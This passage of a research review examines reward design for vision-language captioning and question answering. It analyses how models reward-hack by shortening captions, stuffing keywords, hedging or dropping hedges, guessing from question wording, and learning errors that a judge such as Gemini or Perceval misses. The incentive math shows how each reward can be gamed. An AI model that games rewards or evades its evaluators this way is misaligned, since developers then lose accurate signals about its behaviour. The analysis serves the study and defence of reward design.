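Tang and colleagues also tracked a model as it was trained with a reward based only on questions. Late in the run, the reward kept rising while the captions' correctness fell markedly, an example of Goodhart's law.

CapRL++ adds a reward for staying within a length limit. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens get the full reward, which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072. Without it, more than 30% of the answers in video training grew so long that the system cut them off. But this reward depends only on length, so a 2,000-token caption gets it in full however many of its details are wrong.

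### A stronger judge and shorter captions

The judges in the CapRL experiments were small. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested whether a more capable judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, would solve the problem. The captioning model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was first trained on captions that Gemini wrote for 2 million images, then with reinforcement learning on 10,000 of those images, with eight captions per image.

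In two of the runs, Gemini gave each caption a single "holistic" score from 0 to 10. It received the image and a reference caption in one run, and only the image in the other. In both, the reward rose quickly while captions became much shorter. Hallucinations fell, as expected when captions make fewer statements, but omissions rose, especially in the run without a reference.

The table shows how this changed scores on CAPability, a public captioning benchmark. Both wrong and missing details lower the F1 scores. The last two rows are for the paper's own rewards, explained below.

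| Training | Average | Objects | Object counts | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Holistic score, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Holistic score, no reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, relative reward | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, actor-only reward | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 |

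The judge's instructions explain part of the shortening. They listed coverage among the criteria, but they also told Gemini to penalise hallucination more than omission. Suppose a true detail adds g to the score and a false one costs l. Mentioning a detail that is true with probability p then pays only if

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a false detail lowers the score three times as much as a true one raises it, the model should leave out any detail for which its confidence is below 75%. If the score barely drops when a detail is missing, g is close to zero, and the model should include only details it is certain about. A different instruction might have produced longer captions, so the experiment does not show that every holistic score leads models to omit details.

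### Judging one difference at a time

ClaimDiff-RL keeps the same judge but gives it a narrower task. The judge receives the image, caption A from the model in training (the "actor"), and caption B, a reference that Gemini wrote earlier. The judge then works in three steps.

1. It lists the concrete differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. For each difference, it checks the image and decides whether A, B, both or neither is right.
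3. It names each caption's error, if there is one, and grades its severity. False claims get a 3, omissions a 2 and faults of style a 1.

The reference only suggests what to check. If it is wrong and the actor is right, the error counts against the reference.

At the default setting, errors of severity 1, 2 and 3 weigh 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Write E_A and E_B for the total weight of each caption's errors, D for the number of differences and W for the largest weight, 1.6. The paper tests two rewards:

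$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_A-E_B}{W D},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

$$R_{\text{actor-only}}=1-\frac{E_A}{W D}$$

Clamping sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. The relative reward is above one half when the actor made fewer or milder errors than the reference. The actor-only reward does not depend on the reference's errors.

If the woman's handbag in the earlier photograph were black, the reference caption, "A woman with a brown handbag talks on a cell phone beside a car", would have one false detail. Three possible captions would then score as follows.

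| Actor's caption | D | E_A | E_B | Relative | Actor-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | 3 | 4.10 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone | 2 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| A woman with a black handbag talks on a cell phone beside a car | 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the bench raises the reward a little, but adding the handbag and the car raises it far more, so saying less is no longer the easiest way to get a high reward.

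When the judge finds no differences, D is zero and both rewards take a fixed neutral value. If captions with no detected errors got the maximum reward instead, a caption could get the top score by being too vague for the judge to dispute.

### When an extra detail pays

The two formulas create different incentives for adding details that the reference lacks. Under the relative reward, a true detail counts as an omission by the reference, which is worth 1.25 to the actor, while a false one counts 1.6 against the actor. For an actor that is level with the reference, adding a detail raises the expected reward if the detail is more than 56% likely to be true. Under the actor-only reward, a true detail only increases D. Adding one raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is higher than the current reward, so an actor with a reward of 0.8 should be more than 80% sure of a detail before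 adding it.

This fits what happened in training, where the relative reward produced the longest captions and kept omissions low, while the actor-only reward produced more cautious captions. It also fits the CAPability scores, which rose 2 points on average with the relative reward and stayed level with the actor-only reward.

Three weaknesses remain. First, the judge looks only for differences, so it misses false claims that appear in both captions. This is a real risk because the actor learned to write captions from Gemini, which also wrote the references. Second, true but trivial details increase D and dilute the errors, much as padding does with SHR. According to the paper, the judge also counts repetition as an error, but the published prompt has no rule about it. Third, the reward can encourage guessing about details that the reference mentions. The penalty is 1.25 for omitting such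 a detail and 1.6 for getting it wrong, so, ignoring changes in D, a guess lowers the expected penalty if it has more than about a 22% chance of being right.

### A price for hedging

A model can also protect itself with phrases such as "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a cat". ALOHa, as described earlier, lets such phrases pass. ClaimDiff-RL's judge has instructions to treat them as errors when the image is clear, and a separate rule lowers the reward of captions that hedge too often:

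$$R\leftarrow R\cdot\exp\big(-0.1\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here n_amb is the number of hedging phrases a program finds using a fixed list, and n_free is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption is allowed two. Two extra phrases reduce its reward by 18%, and five extra reduce it by 39%.

With this rule, hedging phrases fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. The rule allows up to 1.1 without penalty, so the model ended up just under the limit. Hallucinations per caption fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

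The rule penalizes hedging, but it does not reduce the model's uncertainty about the image. An uncertain model can drop the word "possibly" and state its guess as fact, and a wrong guess is then penalized only if the judge catches it. The model can also hedge in words that are not on the list, such as "a bottle-like shape". The rule gives the same penalty to a caption that hedges because the photograph is blurred and one that hedges to avoid being marked wrong.

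### The 160-image test

*ClaimDiff-RL* collected 160 images with human-written captions to count hallucinations and omissions separately. Gemini compares a model's caption with the human one and lists contradictions, extra claims and missing facts. It then checks the contradictions and extra claims against the image. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so the count excludes true details that the human writer left out and claims that can't be verified from the image.

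The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the severity weights. The table shows averages per caption for the relative reward, without the hedging rule.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from equal weights to the default removes about two hallucinations for every omission it adds, and the next step removes slightly fewer. Equal weights penalize a wrong guess no more than an omission, which would explain why that model hallucinated most. A developer can choose the weights to suit the reader, which a single holistic score does not allow. But with the default weights and the hedging rule, 111 of the 160 captions still contained at least one hallucination.

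When Gemini judged these captions without human captions as a reference, it found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80. A judge that sees only the image overlooks many missing details, which helps explain why the holistic run without a reference lost the most.

The main problem with this test is that Gemini has too many roles. It wrote the captions that the model first learned from and the references, judged the model's captions during training, and counted the errors in the final evaluation. If the model had learned to make errors that Gemini misses, the error count would fall without the captions becoming more accurate. Only the human captions were written independently of Gemini.

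For the paper, three human experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. This shows that most errors Gemini reports are real, but the review could not detect errors that Gemini missed. The paper also compares Gemini's counts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For hallucinations, the rank correlation was 0.65 on captions from before reinforcement learning, but only about 0.45 on captions from the two ClaimDiff-RL models.

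The researchers attribute the lower agreement to subtler errors in the better captions. Agreement would also be lower if the models had learned to make the kinds of errors that Gemini misses, and the published figures cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 did not judge the holistic runs, so the evidence from outside this test that those runs omitted more comes from CAPability. All runs stopped at step 200 because performance got worse after that.

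### MOCHa's fidelity and adequacy

The idea of rewarding accuracy and coverage separately is older than these judges. In 2023, Ben-Kish and colleagues built MOCHa's reward from two terms. The fidelity term uses a language model trained to compare sentences, which estimates how likely the caption is to contradict captions people wrote for the image. The adequacy term uses a second model to measure how similar in meaning the caption is to those human captions. A further penalty keeps the captioning model close to its original way of writing.

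The adequacy term stops the model from shortening its captions to "A woman", because such a short caption resembles the human ones less. The fidelity term penalizes a caption that says a seated woman is standing. But neither model uses the image. If no human caption mentions a table, an invented glass of wine doesn't contradict any of them, so the fidelity term doesn't penalize it. MOCHa lowered both CHAIR and OpenCHAIR scores, but it was built for short captions, where people's descriptions cover most of what a model writes.

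### CCCaption's two rewards

CCCaption replaces MOCHa's text comparisons with checks against the image. Its completeness reward is the share of questions about the image that a judge can answer from the caption, as in CapRL. Four different models write the questions, about ten per image, so that they cover more of the picture. For the correctness reward, the system breaks the caption into separate claims, and a judge that sees the image scores each one between 0 and 1. The total is

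$$R=\alpha R_{\text{complete}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}}$$

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05. Hallucinations are rare among the claims, so correctness varies little between captions and needs a large weight to have any influence.

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. In the table, "answers" is the accuracy of a model that answers questions from the captions, and "correct" is the score for how accurate the captions' claims are. ChartQA contains charts, and OCRBench contains images with text.

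| Training | ChartQA answers | ChartQA correct | OCRBench answers | OCRBench correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced the most accurate claims but lowered the OCRBench answer score by almost 10 points, presumably because the model left out text that it might misread. The model trained with both rewards beat the original on all four measures, so the combination at least partly prevents both omission and the invention that CapRL's reward allows.

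However, the correctness score rose only from 70.2 to 70.6 over nine image collections, which hardly supports the paper's claim that hallucinations fall significantly. One likely reason is that the system checks at most five claims per caption. If a caption makes 40 claims and four are false, a random sample of five misses all the false ones 57% of the time. A longer caption can therefore contain more undetected errors. The correctness judge is also a copy of the captioning model from before training. It may accept some of the objects that the captioning model hallucinated, although the CLOSE experiments showed that models reject many of their own hallucinations when asked directly.

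### BalCapRL's length conditions

BalCapRL, from Apple, combines three rewards. Precision is the share of the generated caption's claims that are correct, recall is the share of a reference caption's claims that the generated caption covers, and a language score rates clarity, fluency and coherence. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checks the claims.

A claim counts towards precision only if a person could point to its subject in the image. Ye and colleagues added this condition because the model had learned another exploit. Without it, the model described a photograph of three stone blocks as a "serene and contemplative scene" and added a long passage on harmony and the beauty of nature. Such remarks are fluent and nearly impossible to refute. A reader of the captions could answer 75.0% of questions with the condition and 63.5% without it, compared with 70.0% for the original model. However,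 the condition also discourages reasonable inferences, such as that a crowd is waiting for a train.

The length rule sets the language score to zero unless the caption's length falls within a given range relative to the reference. The table shows how different ranges affect Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DCScore combines correctness and completeness, CaptionQA is the question test just mentioned, and in CapArena, a judge chooses between a model's captions and those of other models. Higher scores are better on all three.

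| Allowed length, relative to the reference | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 131 | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| No limit | 81 | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 80 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 121 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 203 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 313 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 |

With no limit on length, the captions became shorter than the original model's, even though the reward included recall. An upper limit alone changed nothing, because the model was avoiding errors by writing less. A lower limit of half the reference's length stopped the shrinking and raised DCScore by more than 12 points when the upper limit was two or three times the reference's length. CapRL++ does need an upper limit, because its reward encourages longer captions.

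How the system combines its rewards matters as much as the limits. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards up before comparing captions, so a precise caption with many gaps can get the same total as a complete one with many errors. Ye and colleagues compare the captions on each reward separately and then add the results. When they switched back to ordinary GRPO, caption length fell to 96 and DCScore to 38.0.

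Within the permitted range, a model can still trade accuracy for coverage. The main results use a weight of 0.1 for precision and 0.3 for each of the other two rewards, so a false claim reduces the total reward relatively little. Mentioning trivial objects that a person can point to in the image also raises precision, even if the caption keeps every error. None of the three benchmarks reports hallucinations separately, so these results cannot show whether the number of false claims fell.

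The choice of upper limit also depends on a judge model. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 times the reference's length slightly improved DCScore and CaptionQA, and the only evidence against it is a steep drop on CapArena. CapArena scores can change with the evaluation setup. In Ye and colleagues' test, CapRL's long captions scored −50.6, worse than the original model's −34.0. When Tang and colleagues ran CapArena with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CapRL scored 17.6, much better than the same original model's −6.9.

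## Rewards for citing visual evidence

Some training rewards give a model credit for mentioning things in the picture, on the theory that a model that names the evidence must have used the image. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on questions about images rather than captions, but one of its rewards checks words against a list of what each image contains, much as CHAIR does.

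### Three rewards for the same questions

In the main task, the model receives an image and a request that may be harmless or dangerous, and must answer or refuse. A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled each request as benign, risky or ambiguous. Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model first on example answers, then with GRPO using one of three rewards.

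The outcome reward depends on the label and on whether the answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a benign request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. If p is the probability that a request is risky, refusing therefore pays better when

$$6p>3(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac13$$

In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of the 649 requests (36%) were risky. A model that could not tell risky requests from the others would earn slightly more by refusing everything. Yao and colleagues deliberately made this reward lopsided to see how it would affect training.

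The answer reward gives the decision less weight and adds as many as 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer, without checking the image.

The evidence reward adds two terms to the answer reward. Both rely on a list E of things visible in the image, which Qwen3.5-397B drew up before training. The lists average 19 entries. If C is the set of content words in the answer and R the set in the reference answer, the weighted terms are

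$$\text{bonus}=0.75\sqrt{\frac{|C\cap E|}{|E|}}\qquad \text{penalty}=1.6\times\frac{|C\setminus(R\cup E)|}{|C|}$$

The bonus resembles object recall, and the penalty resembles CHAIRi applied to every content word. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 for each word in the answer.

### Measuring reward hacking

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. It received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer. Yao and colleagues used its verdicts for three main measures, the reward hacking rate (RHR), the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) and the reward-oracle gap (ROG):

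$$\text{RHR}=\Pr[\,y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\,]$$

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr[\,y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\,]$$

$$\text{ROG}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_{\text{RL},i}-s_{\text{SFT},i})$$

Here y_SFT is the model's answer before reinforcement learning, y_RL is its answer afterwards, r is the training reward, and s is the judge's quality score from 0 to 10. A negative ROG means answers got worse on average. A fourth measure, the worse rate, is the share of requests for which the judge's score fell.

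When NRFR exceeds RHR, hacking is more common among answers whose reward rose than among answers in general. This happened with both the outcome reward and the answer reward at 2B and 32B, and Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because NRFR doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also hacking. Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 requests, and the judge marks 30 of those answers and 10 of the others as hacking. RHR is 40% and NRFR is 50%, even if the model's answers to those same 40 requests were already hacking before training. ROG and the worse rate are better evidence of damage because they directly compare the answers from before and after training.

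The judge's instructions define hacking mainly as needless refusals, canned replies and generic answers that ignore the request or image. They have no criterion for an invented detail in an otherwise helpful answer, so RHR is at best an indirect measure of hallucination.

### The keyword check

The table gives the reward hacking rate on 320 test requests, none of them ambiguous.

| Model size | Outcome reward | Answer reward | Evidence reward |
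|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing answers with a reference reduced hacking at every model size, but adding the keyword check for visual evidence increased it at every size. The increases are small, about seven answers at 2B. They average 2.6 points over the four sizes, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if the answers are independent, so chance could explain them. The evidence is somewhat stronger when training and testing include ambiguous requests. In that setting, the 2B model's hacking rate on 512 requests was 30.6% with the answer reward and 36.7% with the evidence reward.

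Yao and colleagues blame keyword stuffing, and the formulas show why it would raise the reward. Suppose an answer has 20 content words, ten from the reference answer and ten on neither list. Appending all 19 listed things as single words earns the full bonus of 0.75. It also makes the ten unlisted words a smaller share of the answer, which cuts the penalty by 0.39, while the added length lowers the reward by 0.19. The reward rises by 0.95 in total, although the answer is no better. For comparison, answering a benign request instead of refusing it is worth 1.25.

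The model can earn part of this bonus without using the image. In the same example, adding one listed word gains 0.20 and adding one unlisted word loses about 0.05, so a first guess raises the expected bonus if its chance of being on the list is more than about one in five. If the request is about a recipe, a bowl or a table is likely to be listed. A refusal can also earn the bonus, as in "I cannot assist. The image contains knives", an example from the instructions for a second verifier described below.

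But stuffing is a plausible explanation that hasn't been measured, because the published results give hacking rates and not counts of listed words. The penalty could also have done some of the harm, since it applies to accurate words missing from both lists and so discourages specific answers.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of padding exactly, in a task without images. A language model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the request that mattered. The program is simple enough that the right features can be computed for every case. One training reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra citations. That reward ended at 0.940 out of 1, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation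 cited eight features when three decided the case. Word counts stayed ordinary, so a length check would have missed the problem. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

A bonus for listing objects is less perverse for captions than for safety questions, because captions are supposed to name what is in the picture. The bonus would still reward a caption that ends with a list of the objects in the room.

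### A judge for chart questions

Yao and colleagues tried a second verifier on questions about charts. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B checked each answer against the image instead of matching words, and rated it as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. These ratings added 1, 0.25 or −1 to the reward, respectively. Under the verifier's instructions, a refusal that merely lists objects counts as not grounded. The hacking rate was 8.5% with this verifier, down from 10.0% under the answer reward.

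Yao and colleagues conclude that whether evidence rewards help depends on how reliable the verifier is. But their two experiments differed in task as well as verifier, although they describe them as the same intervention with a different verifier. Chart questions have short answers that are easy to check, and hacking was already much rarer on them. The comparison would isolate the verifier's effect only if both versions had been trained on the same questions.

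Another weakness of the chart result is that Qwen3-VL-235B both judged answers during training and did the final grading, as Gemini did in ClaimDiff-RL. On the safety questions, Qwen3-VL-235B had no part in the training reward.

The conclusion may still be right. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a model using a language-model judge to identify which features it cited, and the model did about as well as when trained with the exact score. But identifying the features a text cites is far easier than checking a description against a photograph.

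### Format rewards and larger models

A reward can rise sharply while accuracy barely improves. When Yao and colleagues rewarded chart answers only for their format, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value and the judge's quality scores fell. Accuracy rose by 0.17 for each unit of added reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that checked the answer.

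Larger models hacked less, but increasing model size did not make up for a bad reward. With the outcome reward, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2B to 18.3% at 32B, yet the 32B model's answers got worse on 54.9% of requests and its ROG was −0.64. With the answer reward, ROG was positive at every size, between +0.01 and +0.48. Even then, the 32B model did worse than before on 26.4% of requests, which would not be visible in an average.

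Which model did better depends on the measure. The 32B model with the outcome reward had a lower hacking rate than the 2B model with the answer reward, 18.3% against 25.5%. But the 2B model's answers had improved by 0.21 points on average over its earlier ones, while the 32B model's had become worse.

The training algorithm also affected hacking rates in a deliberately extreme test, where one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other answers lost 1. GRPO's rates were 48% to 53% across three model sizes. RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. GRPO learned to earn this reward most slowly at 2B, so it may seem resistant partly because training ended before it had finished learning to do so.

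All these results come from models in the Qwen family. Qwen models also wrote the labels, reference answers and evidence lists and judged the output, so a blind spot common to the family could affect every stage.

### Penalising only the flagged words

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give no reward for citing visual evidence. Their detector, Perceval, compares an answer's claims with the image and returns the exact passages it flags as wrong. They trained it on errors that Gemini-2.5-Pro had marked in another model's answers, mostly to questions about finding small objects in large images.

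Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage A, based on whether the final answer is correct. Min and colleagues lower it for flagged words:

$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

where m_t is 1 if Perceval flagged word t and 0 otherwise. Naming more objects earns nothing, so this removes the incentive for keyword stuffing.

The penalty is mild, however. At the chosen setting, α = 0.1, a flagged word in an answer with an advantage of 1 still gets an advantage of 0.9. Training therefore raises the probability of the hallucinated word, only slightly less than it does for the words around it. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantage A is zero and hallucinations are not penalized.

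On V\*, a test with 191 detailed images, Perceval raised the 3B model's accuracy from 80.1% with plain GRPO to 83.3%, and the 7B model's from 84.3% to 86.4%. These gains equal six and four more correct answers. Most other benchmarks also improved, but the 3B model did slightly worse on BLINK, a test of basic perception, and the 7B model on ChartQA. Raising α to 0.3 lowered the 3B model's accuracy on V\* to 78.5%, below plain GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty also penalized harmless words inside the flagged passages.

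Min and colleagues also test for reward hacking. During training, the share of answers in which Perceval found a hallucination fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that the rate would have kept falling if the model had been learning to deceive the detector, and they take the levelling off as confirmation that no significant hacking occurred.

This does not follow, because Perceval itself measured the rate. Let H be the true share of answers with a hallucination, d the share of those that Perceval catches, and f the share of clean answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

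$$F=dH+f(1-H)$$

Ignoring false alarms, a measured rate of 20% could mean that 25% of answers contain a hallucination and Perceval catches 80% of them, or that 40% do and Perceval catches half. If the model went from 25% to 40% by learning errors that Perceval misses, the measured rate would stay flat. A steady fall would also be ambiguous, because the model could be hallucinating less or shifting to errors that Perceval misses.

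The benchmark scores are better evidence of a real gain because Perceval did not produce them. But they are based only on final answers, so they cannot show whether the descriptions leading to those answers became more accurate. Testing that would require people or an unrelated model to check the descriptions in answers from early and late in training.

### Answering without looking at the image

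If only the final answer is rewarded, a model that guesses correctly earns as much as one that used the picture. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes models that reach correct answers from the wording of the question and support them with invented claims about the image. Rewards for pointing at objects have a similar loophole. Some models drew a box around the whole image, which contains the object but does not show where it is.

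*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with the images removed. The model trained with GRPO lost almost no accuracy, and the one trained with DAPO gained 3.5% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures.

Part of the problem is that models can often answer the questions without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no image. The models often described the missing images in detail. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark without its images, beat radiologists on the held-out questions. How much can be answered from text alone varies by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), seeing the image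 added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy.

The prompt "Describe this image" contains no such clues, so a captioning model needs at least some information from the picture. Once it has recognised a kitchen, however, it can fill the rest of the caption with things kitchens usually contain, and these details may be right often enough to earn a reward.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked a shortcut as it formed. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos with a reward for correct answers, and regularly measured how often its answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. That share started between 75% and 78%, rose abruptly between about steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at 91%. A second run gave almost the same result. The curve flattened after the shortcut had formed, which is another reason not to read a flat curve as a sign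 that training is going well.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer was correct and shuffling did not change it. With λ at 1, unchanged answers settled at 67% and accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. With λ at 2, unchanged answers settled at 48% and accuracy fell to 55%. The same penalty worked better when applied before the shortcut formed than after.

Xu attributes most of the lost accuracy to inflation from the shortcut, but the reward offers a simpler explanation. A properly formatted answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. With λ at 1, a correct answer that the model also gives when the frames are shuffled earns 0, less than a wrong one. Many questions, such as what colour a car is, do not depend on the order of the frames, so the reward penalises the model for answering them correctly.

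Asking the model questions about the picture's contents is a more direct check. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, found that rewarding answers alone improved a model's reasoning but left its perception errors almost unchanged. Their method, PEARL, attaches a checklist of short visual questions with known answers to each problem. Correct answers to the checklist earn a separate reward, and if the model gets none right in any of its attempts, it does not train on the main problem. Yao and colleagues recommend this kind of gate over a keyword bonus. A single correct answer is enough to pass the gate, but naming extra objects does not help. On MathVerse, a test of mathematical diagrams, the 7B model scored 50.8% with PEARL and 46.4% with plain GRPO.

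*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to captioning. Its model describes the image before answering a question, and earns a second reward if it can answer from the description alone. CapRL rewards captions in a similar way, but its captioning model does not see the questions. The Vision-SR1 model does see the question, so it could guess an answer from it, write the guess into the description and earn both rewards.

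The researchers measured how often the model gave a correct answer when its description was insufficient to support that answer. For the 3B model, the seven published benchmark rates averaged 8.4% with the description reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, the average was 8.7% either way.

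## Checks that separate a better caption from a better score

Before relying on an intelligence test, psychologists check that it gives the same result twice and measures what it should. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same two checks on six hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models.

### Testing the benchmarks

They took four measurements of each benchmark.

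- Test-retest reliability compares the models' scores from two runs with different random seeds.
- Parallel-forms reliability compares their scores before and after a rewording of every question or request.
- Content validity is the share of test items whose answers or annotations people find correct and complete.
- Criterion validity compares the benchmark's scores with people's own verdicts on the same responses.

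All except content validity are correlations. If S is the list of scores that the models get and S′ is the list to compare it with, then

$$r=\frac{\text{Cov}(S,S')}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_{S'}}$$

MMHal and GAVIE, in the table below, use a language model to score answers to free-form questions about images. HQH is Yan and colleagues' own benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
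|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, CHAIR | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free-form questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Free-form questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The yes/no tests give almost the same scores when repeated, but not when the questions are reworded into a parallel form. Yan and colleagues reversed each question so that its correct answer flipped between yes and no, and models that tended to give one answer did much worse. Qwen-VL said yes to 32.5% of the original POPE questions and got 79.1% right. On the reversed questions, it said yes to 2.1% and got 50.0% right. Part of this drop may come from trouble with negation, since "Is there no chair?" is harder than "Is there a chair?".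 POPE's parallel-forms reliability of 0.36 therefore probably understates how stable it is under milder rewording.

Captioning tests also do poorly, for a different reason. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP went from 105 words per caption to 10, and its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Wei and colleagues measured this effect of length. With only 20 model versions, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.79, so the captioning tests may be no more stable than the yes/no ones.

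Content validity ranged from 74% to 90% across the existing benchmarks. POPE scored 84%, close to the 85% of its labels that Neuhaus and Hein confirmed in a separate check.

The raters judged the models' answers to POPE's questions, so POPE's criterion validity of 0.96 shows that the automatic scoring of those answers is sound, but it isn't evidence about captions. The two captioning scores agree less well with raters, partly because people also noticed wrong colours, positions and actions, which neither score counts.

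HQH, whose makers designed it after seeing the other benchmarks fail, does best overall. It has 4,000 questions, and GPT-4o checks the main answer and then counts any false claims the model adds. Counting the added claims can change a ranking. GLM-4V-9B got the main answer wrong less often than Qwen-VL, 32.1% of the time against 40.1%. When added claims were counted too, 42.2% of GLM-4V-9B's responses contained some error, against 40.3% for Qwen-VL, which rarely added anything to its answer.

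These correlations describe differences among models as their developers released them. A benchmark that ranks 20 such models well can still mislead when used to compare one model before and after someone tunes it to that benchmark, because Goodhart's law applies to that comparison.

### Choosing β

F1 weights precision and recall equally. Its general form, F-beta, lets the user choose:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,q\,r}{\beta^2 q+r}$$

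Here q is precision and r is recall. Recall counts as twice as important as precision when β is 2, and half as important when β is 0.5.

*Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) uses this formula for a score called HAR ("hallucination and recall"). Here q is 1 minus a hallucination rate, which in the paper's tables is the average of CHAIRs and CHAIRi. The paper uses HAR to test a decoding intervention that generates an image from the model's first caption and then steers the model away from whatever that image exaggerates. The results for LLaVA-NeXT show how much HAR depends on β. The paper reports HAR only at β = 1, and the other two columns are calculated from the same figures.

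| LLaVA-NeXT | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4% | 6.0% | 64.4% | 0.805 | 0.736 | 0.678 |
| With the intervention | 6.6% | 2.9% | 60.2% | 0.853 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

At β = 1 the intervention scores 0.002 higher than the original model, but the order reverses at a β of about 1.03, so the original scores higher for a reader who values coverage even slightly more than precision. The ranking depends just as much on how q is defined. Including CHAIRs in the average rewards shorter captions, and the captions had shrunk from 168 words to 120 with the intervention. If q uses only CHAIRi, which is closer to precision, the original model scores higher at β = 1, by 0.764 to 0.743.

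HAR can also rise while captions get worse. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, Shi and colleagues kept only the half of their method that pushes the model away from the generated image. HAR rose from 0.730 to 0.736, but they noticed that many captions had become repetitive or described a single object. HAR rose because the fall in CHAIR outweighed a drop in recall from 81.0% to 76.6%, and neither CHAIR nor recall measures repetition.

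### Helpfulness and truthfulness in PROVE

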